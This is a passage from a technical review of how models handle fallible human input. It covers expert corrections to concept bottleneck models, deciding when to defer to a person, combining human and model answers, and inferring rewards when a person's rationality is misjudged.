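A single correction from the expert raised accuracy by about 4 points, but correcting all seven concepts erased more than half of that gain. This is probably because overwriting a concept helps only if the person is right about it more often than the model is. The model could do no better than chance at detecting whether a robot had knees, so an expert who was right 80 per cent of the time was a big improvement. If the model is right about another concept 95 per cent of the time, letting the same expert overwrite it quadruples the error rate, from 5 to 20 per cent. The expert's chance of getting all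 seven concepts right is 0.8⁷, or about 21 per cent.

More corrections don't always lower accuracy. Skirzyński and colleagues also tried a rule under which a robot's type depended on three concepts, two of which the model detected no better than chance. Under this rule, the expert brought accuracy to 89.8 per cent with one correction and 90.6 per cent with all of them. This fits the same explanation, because mistakes about the other four concepts have little effect on the answer, and the second concept that the model detected poorly also needed correcting.

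A system could avoid much of the damage by using Bayes' rule to combine each correction with its own estimate, as in the example of the clinician's override, instead of overwriting the estimate. Suppose an expert who is right 80 per cent of the time says that a robot has no knees. A system that had put the probability of knees at 0.5 would lower it to 0.20, while one that had put it at 0.95 would lower it only to 0.83. Overwriting would give 0 in both cases. This method relies on the same assumptions as the clinician example, and the system would need to know the expert's accuracy on each concept separately. Alternatively, a model could learn which concepts to hand over to a person.

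More elaborate models did not solve the problem. Skirzyński and colleagues also tested two variants, ProbCBM and ECBM. Perfect corrections to every concept raised both by more than 3 points, but the fallible expert's corrections lowered ProbCBM from 86.8 to 84.3 per cent and ECBM from 87.3 to 85.4. A developer who had tested them only with perfect corrections would have concluded that intervention helps. The concept embedding model rose only from 84.2 to 84.6 per cent. The plain bottleneck model gained most from the fallible expert, though in this test it had every concept it needed, which a real model often won't.

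### Where the errors fall

The LLM and the simulated expert were about equally accurate on average, but over two sets of concepts, the bottleneck model recovered 42 per cent of the possible gain with the expert and only 11 per cent with the LLM. The difference arose because the LLM was right about knees only 50 per cent of the time, whereas the expert was right about them 80 per cent of the time, as it was about everything else.

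Skirzyński and colleagues confirmed this by swapping only the two sources' answers about knees. With one correction per robot, accuracy with the LLM's answers rose from 83.9 to 88.5 per cent, and accuracy with the expert's fell from 88.6 to 84.0. Swapping their answers on any other single concept changed accuracy by at most 1.2 percentage points.

Average accuracy is therefore a poor way to choose a corrector. Someone who is right 50 per cent of the time about knees and 85 per cent of the time about the other six concepts averages 80 per cent, the same as the simulated expert. But if the system only ever asks about knees, this person is useless, while the expert is still very useful. A hospital choosing who should check a diagnostic model would do better to test candidates on the findings the model tends to get wrong, especially those that can change the diagnosis.

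A concept that is hard for the model may well be hard for people too, and Collins and colleagues point out that asking a person about such a concept is not ideal. The simulation spread the expert's errors evenly over all the concepts, so the expert was no more likely to err on the hard ones. A real expert with the same average accuracy could easily recover less than 42 per cent of the possible gain.

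### Correct answers that don't help

A fall in accuracy after an intervention doesn't prove that the person made a mistake. In one version of the robot task, the training data covered only six of the ten foot shapes. The concept list had no entry for the other four, so a user who saw the problem could not correct it. Even after perfect corrections to every listed concept, the model identified 77 per cent of the robots with unfamiliar feet, compared with 92 per cent of the others.

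In another version, an image-recognition model called CLIP supplied the concept labels for training, as developers sometimes do to save money. Correct interventions then lowered the bottleneck model's accuracy from 71.9 per cent to 60.8 after one correction and to 53.6 after every concept was corrected. The researchers attribute this to *leakage*. The exact value of a concept, say 0.63 rather than 0.67, can carry extra information about the picture, and f learns to use it. Overwriting the value with 0 or 1 destroys that information. To check this, they rounded each of the model's predicted values to 0 or 1. This changed no concept from present to absent or the reverse, but accuracy fell by a similar amount.

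The same thing happened with real photographs. Skirzyński and colleagues trained models on 25 bird species from the CUB dataset and then corrected every concept. Accuracy rose from 39.6 to 70.6 per cent in the model trained on human concept labels, and fell from 84.8 to 44.5 per cent in the model trained on concept labels from CLIP. Each figure comes from a single training run, but the difference is very large.

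A developer's mistaken belief can also take away most of the benefit of correct interventions. Developers sometimes constrain the direction in which a concept can affect the label, for instance so that a warning sign can never make a disease less likely. In the robot task, knees counted against one of the two types, but a developer could plausibly have assumed the opposite. A constraint based on that assumption reduced the weight on knees to zero. Training accuracy fell only from 93.0 to 91.5 per cent, and accuracy before interventions improved because the model no longer relied on a feature it couldn't detect. But correcting every concept now added only 1 or 2 percentage points of accuracy instead of about 8.

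### What people do when they can intervene

All the corrections so far came from datasets or simulations. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole et al., 2026) reports two studies with human participants. In the first, 363 people judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent. In the second, 342 people told two species of sparrow apart. Each person classified ten items, and the model's answer was right for eight of them. The researchers assigned people to work alone, to see only the model's answer, to see its answer and its six concepts, or to see both and be able to switch the concepts on or off.

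| | Emails | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong concepts that people altered | 22% | 33% |
| Correct concepts that people altered | 9% | 5% |
| Accuracy on items where they intervened | 82% | 88% |
| Accuracy on items where they didn't | 83% | 79% |
| People who never intervened | 36% | 35% |

People were clearly more likely to alter wrong concepts than correct ones, but they left most of the wrong ones unchanged. They altered correct concepts at a low rate, but most concepts are correct, so even a low rate can account for a large share of the changes. If one concept in six is wrong, these rates imply that 43 per cent of the concepts people altered in the bird task had been correct, and 67 per cent in the email task.

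Some of those alterations weren't mistakes. The instructions invited people to change concepts just to see whether the classification would change. Whether an email has an "operational tone" is also partly a matter of opinion. When two of the researchers labelled the concepts independently, they agreed on 90 per cent of them for the birds but only 74 per cent for the emails.

People were more accurate when they intervened on birds, but for emails the one-point difference was not significant. Bogani and colleagues suggest that interventions help when people find the task difficult and the concepts are easy to see. However, people chose when to intervene, and they may have done so on birds they could see clearly. The assigned groups give a fairer comparison, and between them the ability to intervene made almost no difference on average. People who could change the concepts were right 83 per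 cent of the time in both studies, while people who could only look at them were right 83 per cent for emails and 82 per cent for birds.

The researchers found a clearer benefit when they left out everyone who never intervened. Accuracy in the bird task then rose to 86 per cent, significantly above the 79 per cent achieved by people who saw only the model's answer. The researchers acknowledge that those who chose to intervene may simply have been more motivated, but doubt that this explains everything, since leaving out people who never intervened made no comparable difference in the email study. That argument is weak because the two groups of participants may have differed in effort. The researchers excluded 38 per cent of the people they recruited for the bird study, mostly for failing attention checks, against 9 per cent in the email study. If effort varied more in the bird study, motivation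 could have mattered more there too.

Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) had earlier run two smaller studies, reported in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*. Twelve doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed ten skin images, and 104 mostly non-expert players played blackjack with advice from a model. Many people again left the concepts alone. Only 7 of the 12 experts intervened, and only 23 of the 52 players who could. Experts who intervened were right 78.6 per cent of the time and those who didn't 78.0 per cent, a negligible difference in so small a group. Players who intervened weren't significantly more accurate either than those who could have but didn't. With a deliberately weakened model, they scored 84.3 per cent against 75.7. In a group that also saw which parts of the picture the weakened model relied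 on, they scored 86.6 against 83.5. With the accurate model, they did no better.

In most cases the interventions made the concepts more accurate without improving the model's final answers. Only 14 of the experts' 93 interventions changed the predicted diagnosis, which suggests that the experts were often correcting features that had little effect on the model's predictions. Intervening also made the blackjack players more likely to agree with the model, without a significant gain in accuracy. Furby and colleagues interpret this as a sign of misplaced trust.

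The two teams disagreed about whether users should be able to express uncertainty. Furby and colleagues provided sliders from 0 to 1, while Bogani and colleagues allowed only on and off because they thought people would interpret intermediate values in different ways. Neither team compared the two designs, so it remains untested whether people make better decisions when they can enter intermediate values.

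The sliders also made it unclear why a person had changed a concept. Furby and colleagues counted an intervention as an error correction if the person changed a concept once and moved it close to 0 or 1. By that definition, only 83 of the players' 243 interventions were corrections. In the rest, players could have been expressing doubt or testing how the model would respond, and a slider left at 0.6 looks the same in both cases. A separate "what if" mode would let people experiment without the system recording each trial value as their belief.

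## Deciding when to ask a person and how much to believe the answer

In the email and bird studies by Bogani and colleagues, participants had to notice a wrong concept before they could correct it, and they left most of the wrong ones uncorrected. A system could instead estimate when it is likely to be wrong and ask for help. But the person it asks may also be wrong, so the system has to decide whether a question is worth asking and how far to trust the answer.

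### When a question is worth asking

*Learning to defer* is a family of methods for training a model either to answer a case itself or to hand it to a person (*deferral*). Developers usually score such a system by its *zero-one loss*, which is 1 for a wrong final answer and 0 for a right one, whether the model or the person gave it. Each deferral takes up someone's time, so a developer can add a penalty, λ, for each one. If λ is 0.05, 20 deferrals count as much as one wrong answer.

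If m is the model's chance of being right about a case and h is the person's, the expected loss is 1 − m when the model answers and 1 − h + λ when it asks. The system should therefore defer when

h − λ > m

Suppose the model is 85 per cent sure, its confidence is well calibrated, and λ, the added loss from asking, is 0.05. If the person is right about such cases 92 per cent of the time, asking has an expected loss of 0.08 + 0.05 = 0.13, compared with 0.15 for the model's own answer, so the system should ask. If the person is right 80 per cent of the time, asking has an expected loss of 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25, so the model should answer.

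Under the oracle assumption, h is always 1, so the system asks whenever its confidence is below 95 per cent. If the person is right only 80 per cent of the time, the system should ask only when its confidence is below 75 per cent. Between 75 and 95 per cent, the burden of asking outweighs the benefit, and above 80 per cent asking also makes the answer less accurate.

The rule depends on the person's accuracy on the case at hand, which may be far from their average. Nalisnick and colleagues prove that a system can defer perfectly without an exact figure for this accuracy, as long as it can tell which side of the threshold each case falls on. That can still take a lot of data. In the example, the threshold is 90 per cent. If a person's true accuracy is 92 per cent, it would take over 700 checked cases to put their measured accuracy two standard errors above the threshold. Mistakes this close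 to the threshold add little to the expected loss, though. Never asking this person would add only 0.02 per case.

### Training a model to ask

Minimising the zero-one loss directly is computationally intractable, so developers use a substitute. They add "defer" to the model's list of possible answers and train it on cases for which they know both the truth and what the person said. Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues (2025), in *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models*, use this penalised loss:

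loss = L(correct answer) + (1 − λ) · [person right] · L(defer) + λ · [person wrong] · Σ L(k)

L(k) is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives to option k. Each square bracket equals 1 if its statement is true and 0 if not, and the sum runs over every option except "defer". The first term rewards the correct answer, the second rewards deferring when the person was right, and the third discourages deferring when the person was wrong.

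This loss leads to the rule above. Over many similar cases, "defer" receives an average weight of (1 − λ)h, and the model's best answer receives m + λ(1 − h). Training with cross-entropy, the standard version of the loss, makes the model's probabilities proportional to these weights, so the model defers when (1 − λ)h > m + λ(1 − h), which simplifies to h − λ > m. The model therefore defers to the person who is right 92 per cent of the time, where the weights are 0.874 for deferring and 0.854 for answering, but not to the person who is right 80 per cent of the time, where they are 0.76 and 0.86.

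That result assumes unlimited data and a model flexible enough to fit it. When Pugnana and colleagues trained on 800 synthetic examples, the version of the loss they used mattered a great deal. With a perfect human and λ at 0.5, a system should never ask about a yes-or-no concept, because its best guess is always at least 50 per cent likely to be right. Their preferred version, asymmetric softmax, never asked, but the cross-entropy version asked about 17 per cent of the concepts, even though both have the same theoretical guarantee.

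### Asking about one concept at a time

The *deferring concept bottleneck model* of Pugnana and colleagues applies this method to each concept and to the final label. For each concept, the model can output "present", "absent" or "defer". If it defers, the system uses the person's answer for that concept. A second stage then takes all the concepts and either predicts the label or defers to the person.

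The researchers simulated people who were right 100, 80 or 60 per cent of the time about both concepts and labels. The table shows their results on the synthetic data, averaged over five training runs.

| Human accuracy | λ | Concepts asked about | Labels asked about | Concept accuracy | Label accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 100% | 0.1 | 76% | 35% | 99.5% | 98.0% |
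| 100% | 0.2 | 52% | 5% | 97.5% | 88.6% |
| 80% | 0 | 56% | 10% | 88.2% | 84.4% |
| 80% | 0.1 | 20% | 1% | 86.7% | 82.0% |
| 60% | 0 | 3% | 0% | 83.0% | 83.0% |
| 60% | 0.1 | 0% | 0% | 83.0% | 82.1% |

The model learned not to ask the least accurate human, even when asking carried no penalty. With the human who was right 80 per cent of the time, it asked selectively. Its implied accuracy was roughly 99 per cent on the concepts it kept and would have been roughly 74 per cent on those it handed over, so asking raised accuracy on those concepts by about 6 percentage points. The simulated robot expert in the previous section was also right 80 per cent of the time, but its corrections replaced the model's values even where the model was more accurate.

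The gain in label accuracy was much smaller. The model got about 83 per cent of labels right without asking any questions. Asking the human who was right 80 per cent of the time about more than half of the concepts added between 1 and 2 points, which is within the variation between runs. Even perfect answers about every concept raised label accuracy only to about 91 per cent if the human couldn't also supply labels. The loss also counts mistakes about all concepts equally, whether or not a concept affects the label. To keep their theoretical guarantee, Pugnana and colleagues train the concept stage without any feedback from the label stage, so the system cannot reserve its questions for the concepts that affect the label.

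Each of these simulated people was also equally accurate on every case, so the model only had to learn how accurate they were overall. With real experts, learning which cases they are good at is likely to be the harder problem.

The test on CUB, a collection of bird photographs, came closer to this. Pugnana and colleagues drew the human's answers about concepts from the annotators' certainty ratings, but assumed that the human always knew the species. At a λ of 0.05 or less, label accuracy was close to 100 per cent because the system left almost every bird to the human. The model named about 75 per cent of the birds itself at a λ of 0.1, and about 89 per cent at 0.5. Concept accuracy levelled off at about 95 per cent, and the option to ask about concepts did not clearly improve label accuracy. The researchers attribute this to errors in the human answers.

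For one CUB photograph of a Nelson's sharp-tailed sparrow, the model selected five of the 112 concepts for a human to label. Several were hard to see, with grass covering part of the bird's underparts and its back barely visible. Some of the human's answers were wrong, but together the answers corrected the model's species prediction. In other photographs, the human gave wrong answers about a belly or tail that the picture didn't show.

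Asking about the label is most useful when the list of concepts is incomplete. CIFAR-10H contains 10,000 small photographs with labels from real people, but the concepts that Pugnana and colleagues added were not enough to tell a deer from a cat. When asking carried no penalty and the human was always right about concepts, the full system, which could ask about both concepts and labels, reached 98.4 per cent accuracy while giving 82 per cent of the labels itself. A version that could ask only about labels reached 91.9 per cent, and one that could ask only about concepts reached 90.7 per cent.

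### When the person knows something the system doesn't

In the earlier example of the shared X-ray, a clinician could improve on the model only by knowing something that wasn't in the image. Nalisnick and colleagues point out that a system has to decide whether to ask a person without access to that extra information, so it may fail to detect when the person has an advantage.

Suppose the model is 85 per cent sure in a group of similar cases. The clinician has examined half of these patients and is right about 98 per cent of them, but is right about only 66 per cent of the others. The clinician's average is 82 per cent, which is lower than the model's 85 per cent, so a system that can't tell the two halves apart never asks, even if there is no penalty for asking. The team is then right 85 per cent of the time. Asking only about the patients the clinician has examined would raise that to 91.5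 per cent.

More training data won't help here, because the X-ray doesn't show who has examined the patient. Adding a box to the form to record this would help. Nalisnick and colleagues also describe a problem at the other extreme. To predict in finer detail when an expert will be right, a system has to learn more of what the expert knows, and eventually it may no longer need to ask.

### Combining the answer with the model's own

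Learning to defer drops the oracle assumption when deciding whether to ask a person, but reinstates it by treating the person's answer as final. In the example with a model that is 85 per cent sure and a person who is right 92 per cent of the time, suppose the question has a yes-or-no answer and the two err independently. The person's answer is then right about 98 per cent of the time when the model agrees with it, but only 67 per cent of the time when the model disagrees. It is still more likely to be right than wrong after a disagreement, but there is good reason to seek another opinion.

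With more than two possible answers, it also matters which mistakes the person tends to make. Kerrigan and colleagues combine the person's answer i with the model's calibrated probabilities m by the formula

P(truth is j) = φᵢⱼ mⱼ / Σₖ φᵢₖ mₖ

where φᵢⱼ, an entry in the person's confusion matrix, is the probability that they answer i when the truth is j. This is Bayes' rule from the clinician's override, extended to many answers. In one of their examples, a person called a bear a dog, while the model gave "bear" a calibrated probability of 0.78. The combination lowered that to 0.74 and kept the right answer.

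The outcome depends heavily on the person's habits. Suppose a model gives 0.78 to bear, 0.10 to dog and 0.12 to all other animals, and the person says "dog". They recognise 90 per cent of dogs and call 1 per cent of the other animals dogs. If they also mistake 30 per cent of bears for dogs, the formula gives

- bear: 0.30 × 0.78 = 0.234
- dog: 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.090
- other: 0.01 × 0.12 = 0.001

Dividing by the total gives bear a probability of 0.72. If the person mistakes only 2 per cent of bears for dogs, the probability of bear falls to 0.15 and that of dog rises to 0.84.

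Combining a person's answers with a model's reduced errors in Kerrigan and colleagues' tests on photographs. On CIFAR-10H, people made errors on 4.6 per cent of the images and the model on 6.1 per cent, but the combination on only 2.9 per cent. On ImageNet-16H, a set of deliberately distorted photographs, people made errors on 10.0 per cent, the model on 11.1 per cent and the combination on 6.6 per cent. So even a model that is less accurate than the person can improve the person's answers. However, combining requires someone to label every image, whereas a deferring system needs a person for only some of them.

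The confusion matrix still treats all of a person's "dog" answers alike, whether they were 51 or 99 per cent sure. Nalisnick and colleagues prove that, under fairly general conditions, this loses part of what the person knows. Several independent answers would recover some of what is lost. A later method by Steyvers and colleagues (2022) uses the person's confidence as well as the model's. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) reports that this method also yields conditions under which a human and a model together outperform several humans or several models.

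### When both make the same mistakes

Like the calculation for the clinician's override, the formula assumes that the person and the model err independently. Consider a yes-or-no question on which the model is right 85 per cent of the time and the person 80 per cent. These averages are compatible with very different patterns of error:

| | Independent errors | Coinciding errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 68% | 75% |
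| Only the model wrong | 12% | 5% |
| Only the person wrong | 17% | 10% |
| Both wrong | 3% | 10% |
| Accuracy when they agree | 96% | 88% |

A system that treats the two sets of errors as independent will report 96 per cent confidence whenever the two answers agree. If the errors coincide as in the second column, agreed answers are right only 88 per cent of the time, so they are wrong almost three times as often as the reported confidence implies. Coinciding errors also lower the accuracy that deferral can reach. A system that always chose the correct answer when at least one of the two gave it would be right 97 per cent of the time in the first column, but only 90 per cent in the second.

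Kerrigan and colleagues found that the dependence between people and models was fairly weak in their two sets of photographs. They note that the formula can pick the right answer even when the independence assumption fails. Its probabilities are more sensitive to that failure. When Nalisnick and colleagues varied how well calibrated a model was on ImageNet-16H, the best-calibrated version never produced the best combined predictions.

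One experiment tested whether the effect of a model's calibration on combined accuracy depends on the information the model shares with a person. It used HAM10000, a set of skin-lesion photographs with each patient's age and sex and the lesion's location. The model received only the photographs and was paired with simulated humans. The best-calibrated model gave the best combination when the human had only the patient's details, but the worst-calibrated model gave the highest combined accuracy when the human had only the photograph. So improving a model's calibration may make the combined answer worse if the person and the model look at the same picture.

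### Relying on an AI of unknown quality

Byun and Wilder study the same problem from the perspective of a person who receives an AI's prediction and doesn't know how good it is. They ask when the person can use the prediction and be guaranteed to do no worse, on average, than by ignoring it, as long as the AI's quality falls within stated limits.

In their basic model, the person and the AI each estimate a quantity θ, such as the effect of a planned experiment, with normally distributed errors. The person knows how their own estimates relate to θ and to the AI's estimates, but not how closely the AI's estimates track θ. They know only a minimum, δ, for the covariance between the two (a measure of how far they rise and fall together). If δ is positive and the errors of person and AI are uncorrelated or negatively correlated, the person can always gain by moving their estimate slightly in the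 direction the AI suggests. If the errors may be positively correlated, a gain is guaranteed only when

γ < δ × v

where γ is the largest plausible covariance between the errors and v is the share of the variance in the person's estimates that remains once θ is known. With δ = 0.4 and v = 0.25, the person can tolerate a γ of up to 0.1. A better expert with a v of 0.1 can tolerate only 0.04. If the person knew exactly how good the AI was, almost any new information in its estimates would help, so much of the difficulty comes from not having checked the AI against the truth.

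Byun and Wilder then compared people's errors with those of the language models GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. They used 7,383 human forecasts from ForecastBench, a collection of forecasting questions, along with predictions for 43 social science survey experiments. In their main results, the correlation between human and AI errors was 0.96 on ForecastBench and 0.22 for the experiments. The AI forecasts added nothing measurable to recalibrated human forecasts on ForecastBench, but reduced the mean squared error by about 3 per cent for the experiments.

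Part of the ForecastBench correlation comes from chance in the events themselves, because forecasters who independently and sensibly give an event a 70 per cent chance will all be off by the same amount if it doesn't happen. Another reason for caution is that the forecasts were unusually poor before recalibration, with a mean squared error of 0.51 for people and 0.45 for the AI. Answering 50 per cent to every yes-or-no question would score 0.25.

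The researchers also tried prompts meant to make the AI's errors less like people's. Only one of 12 combinations of prompt and task turned a positive correlation negative. In that case, telling the AI to reason as a contrarian about the survey experiments changed the correlation from 0.22 to −0.34. The AI's own error rose from 0.029 to 0.035, but combining its predictions with human ones gave better results than before, with an error about 6 per cent below that of the recalibrated human predictions alone. An organisation that picks an AI adviser on accuracy alone could therefore choose the less useful one.

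### Estimating accuracy when nobody learns the truth

All these methods need an estimate of how often the person is right. Kerrigan and colleagues found that ten cases with known answers could be enough to improve on both the person and the model. Ten cases are too few to estimate a matrix with 256 entries, so the method starts by assuming that the person is usually right, with the model's accuracy as a first guess at the person's. It then adjusts that assumption using the data.

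If the truth never comes out, agreement can stand in for it under strict conditions. Suppose the model is known to be right on 85 per cent of yes-or-no questions, the person agrees with it on 71 per cent, and their errors are independent. If the person's accuracy is b, then

0.85b + 0.15(1 − b) = 0.71

and b is 0.80. With a third independent judge, even the model's accuracy can be unknown. If all three do better than chance and err equally often in both directions, the agreement rates of the three pairs are enough to work out each one's accuracy.

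Kerrigan and colleagues use a more general procedure, *expectation-maximisation*. It starts with a guess at the person's confusion matrix and the model's calibration, and uses them to calculate the probability that each possible answer is correct in each case. It then re-estimates the confusion matrix and the calibration, using those probabilities as provisional labels, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing much.

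Such estimates can be badly wrong when the person and the model make errors on the same cases. In the second column of the table above, the two agree 85 per cent of the time. Putting 0.85 on the right-hand side of the equation gives b = 1, so a person who is wrong in one case in five appears to be perfect. The problem can't be detected from the agreement rate, but checking even a small sample of cases by some independent means, such as a biopsy, would probably expose an error this large.

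The sample should include cases that the system would normally have answered itself. If the system checks people only on the cases it hands them, it measures their accuracy on those cases alone, and it can't detect improvement in someone it has stopped asking. When staff change, a deferring model trained on one clinician's answers may need retraining, because it is fitted to that clinician's strengths. A confusion matrix is separate from the model, so a hospital could replace just the matrix after checking the new clinician's first few cases.

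## Inferring goals from people who make mistakes

No test can show what a person wants in the way that a biopsy can show whether a clinician was right about a lesion. Someone who takes the long way home every evening may enjoy the walk, or may not know about the shortcut. *Reward inference* means inferring what people value from what they do. Its main family of methods, *inverse reinforcement learning*, searches for a reward function (a numerical score for each outcome or action) that would explain the behaviour. A robot that has learned what someone values can act on those values in situations where it has no behaviour to copy.

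The walk home is ambiguous because what we can conclude from it depends on how people choose. A system that infers rewards therefore needs an observation model of how people make choices.

### What β can and cannot reveal

The usual choice is the Boltzmann model, which extends Jeon and colleagues' two-option formula to any number of options. The probability of choosing an option is proportional to exp(β × reward). If three options have rewards of 2, 1 and 0 and β is 1, the person picks them 67, 24 and 9 per cent of the time. As before, a β of zero means random choice and an infinite β means always choosing the best option. When an action has later consequences, the system replaces its immediate reward with the total reward expected from taking it. Developers also use the two-option case to train language models.

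Choices reveal only the product of β and the difference in reward. Suppose a driver picks a fast route, A, over a smooth one, B, 73 per cent of the time. The odds are 0.73 / 0.27, or about 2.7, and their natural logarithm is about 1, so β times the difference in reward is about 1. The difference is therefore about 1 if β is 1, 2 if β is 0.5, and 0.25 if β is 4.

Getting the scale wrong is harmless if the system only has to pick the driver's favourite route, because multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change their order. It matters when the system weighs the driver's preference against something measured on another scale. Suppose ice adds a 10 per cent risk of a skid on route A, and a designer has assigned a skid a loss of 5. The expected loss is 0.5, so the car should take A if the gap in reward between the routes is 1 or 2, but B if the gap is 0.25.

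Combining different kinds of feedback causes a similar problem. Suppose a person's β is 0.5 when they demonstrate a task and 4 when they compare two options, and the system assumes 1 for both. It will halve every gap it learns from demonstrations and quadruple every gap it learns from comparisons. If a preference of 2 appears only in demonstrations and a preference of 0.5 appears only in comparisons, the system will infer 1 for the first and 2 for the second.

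### Overestimating and underestimating reliability

The assumed β also determines how quickly a system becomes confident. Suppose a person prefers either A or B by one unit, and the system sees one choice after starting with no idea which they prefer. The person's real β is 1, so they choose their preferred option 73 per cent of the time. The penalty in the table is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the system gives to the person's true preference, averaged over right and wrong choices. Lower penalties are better.

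| Assumed β | Confidence that the person prefers what they chose | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 56% | 0.64 |
| 1 (correct) | 73% | 0.58 |
| 4 | 98% | 1.09 |
| Choice ignored | 50% | 0.69 |

Setting β four times too low does little harm, but setting it four times too high leaves the system with a worse estimate than if it had seen nothing, because it assigns near-certainty to the wrong answer 27 per cent of the time. Such confident errors are especially worrying if the system also uses its estimate to decide whether to obey the person.

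*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) found the same asymmetry in simulations. Simulated people gave feedback on routes through a grid of coloured cells, where each colour carried a reward. They could demonstrate a route, choose between two routes or stop a robot partway along its route. The system first estimated β from five pieces of feedback for each of four known reward functions, then inferred an unknown reward function from five more.

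The researchers compared this fitted β with a default of 1 and with the true value, measuring how much reward the robot lost by acting on what it had inferred. The fitted β did about as well as the true one, and much better than the default when people made many mistakes. The default did little harm when people were more reliable than it implied. Ghosal and colleagues therefore advise developers who can't estimate β well to err on the low side. They also prove that the probability the model assigns to a person's mistake under the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. In the example above, it is 27 per cent at β = 1 and under 2 per cent at β = 4.

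### Biases that help and biases that mislead

β describes random error, but many human errors are systematic. People put too much weight on the near future, for example, or overestimate their control over chance events. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, tested how such biases affect reward inference. They used simulated people because nobody knows a real person's true reward function, so there would be nothing to check the inference against.

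A perfect planner scores an action by its immediate reward plus the value of the situations it may lead to. Chan and colleagues changed one part of this calculation at a time to produce eight kinds of imperfect planner, including short-sighted, optimistic and noisy ones. They placed each in 20 small random environments with 64 candidate reward functions, and gave the system inferring the reward an exact model of the planner's flaw. With 30 observed steps, the system learned more from seven of the eight kinds, at some strength of the flaw, than from a perfect planner. The exception was the planner with a distorted sense of gains and losses.

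A driving simulation shows how this can happen. A driver had to merge into traffic, and the system had to work out which of four reward functions the driver had. When the driver planned seven steps ahead, the system typically gave the right one a probability of 25 per cent, no better than guessing. When the driver planned only three steps ahead, that rose to 50 per cent. The far-sighted driver merged in much the same way under all four reward functions, but the short-sighted driver went off the road to overtake when speed mattered enough, which revealed that preference. Noise can be informative for a similar reason. Someone who never errs always picks A over B, whether they like it slightly more or vastly more, whereas someone whose choices are noisy picks A more often the more they like it.

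This advantage depends on knowing the bias. When Chan and colleagues had the system assume a Boltzmann model with a β of 10 for people with other biases, the harm to its inferences was much greater than the differences between correctly modelled biases. In some cases the system would have done better to ignore the behaviour and keep its initial guess. One simulated person, who looked at most four steps ahead, headed for a nearby reward because a larger one was beyond that range. Under the Boltzmann model, this was evidence that the distant reward was not much larger.

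An imperfect model of the person's bias could still help the system. In many cases, knowing the kind of bias but not its strength worked much better than the Boltzmann assumption. Even mistaking one form of short-sightedness for another did less harm than ignoring short-sightedness altogether.

A β of 10 treats people as nearly infallible, so some of the damage may have come from overconfidence rather than from missing the bias. The later experiments by Ghosal and colleagues help separate these two causes, because they fitted β to people with biases the system didn't know about. Fitting helped with short-sighted people and with people who cared mostly about the most intense moment of an experience, but not with optimists or pessimists. The β that best described an optimist varied from one reward function to another, so an estimate from the practice tasks didn't carry over. A system that knew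 the true bias often did far better than one with a fitted β.

Ghosal and colleagues also tested seven real people, who gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five assigned reward functions. Slippery controls made the demonstrations difficult. Fitting β on four of the reward functions improved inference of the fifth from demonstrations, but it made no real difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The benefit of fitting β was particularly large when the system could choose which kind of feedback to request. In the simulations, demonstrations were the most informative feedback from reliable people, but comparisons were better when people were unreliable, because a choice between two well-chosen routes leaves less room for uninformative mistakes. A system that overestimates people's skill at demonstrating will therefore request demonstrations when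 comparisons would be more informative, and then misinterpret the demonstrations it gets.

### How wrong the model of a person can be

No model of human choice will be exact, so it matters whether a nearly correct model leads to nearly correct inferred rewards. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that it may not. They measure the distance between real and assumed behaviour by the KL divergence, which is zero when both give every action the same probability. For any task with a continuous range of actions, and any set of observed choices, they can construct a person whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the assumed model but whose inferred reward has a squared error more than half the largest possible.

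In an example from Hong and colleagues, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and a hidden value θ determines whether they like low numbers (θ near 0) or high ones (θ near 1). The system observes one choice, the number 1, and infers that θ is near 1. θ is actually near 0, but the person is strangely drawn to a tiny range of numbers around 1. The range is so narrow that the person would rarely pick anything in it, so their overall behaviour hardly differs from what the model predicts. The researchers consider this unlikely in practice, because the quirk has to coincide exactly with the observed choices.

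They also prove a more encouraging result:

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2 / c) × average KL divergence

This holds under three conditions. First, a system with the correct model of the person must recover the true reward values, and no others, from the data. The bound therefore covers only the error that the wrong model adds. Second, both the person's real behaviour and the assumed model must be *strongly log-concave* in the reward values. If we plot the logarithm of an action's probability against a reward value, the curve must bend downwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount, c, so it can't fall and then rise again. Third, the guarantee is an average over the datasets that the person might produce, so a single unlucky dataset can still mislead the system. The KL divergence is also an average, taken over the situations the person would encounter.

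The bound is linear in the squared error. If c is 0.5, a divergence of 0.02 guarantees an average squared error of at most 0.08, or a typical error of about 0.28. Halving that typical error to 0.14 requires cutting the divergence to a quarter, or 0.005.

Ordinary behaviour can break the second condition. Hong and colleagues describe a small grid in which moving up is best if a certain reward is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not if it is between 4 and 6. But in their simulations of people who were short-sighted, misjudged the environment or were still learning a task, small errors in the model of the person led to small errors in the inferred reward.

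They then recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The system had to infer the pad's position. People tended to compensate too little for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways, so a system that assumed they were expert pilots was liable to infer the wrong position. The researchers trained a program to imitate the ten players, then gradually shifted the system's model of the player from a near-perfect pilot towards this imitation. The error in the inferred position shrank as the model moved closer to the imitation. However, the test involved only one unknown quantity, and the combined play of ten people may be easier to model than that of any one of them.

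This is consistent with the large errors that Chan and colleagues found. The bound allows a large error when the divergence is large, and a person who can't see more than four steps ahead chooses very differently from a Boltzmann chooser with a β of 10.

### Theory since the early simulations

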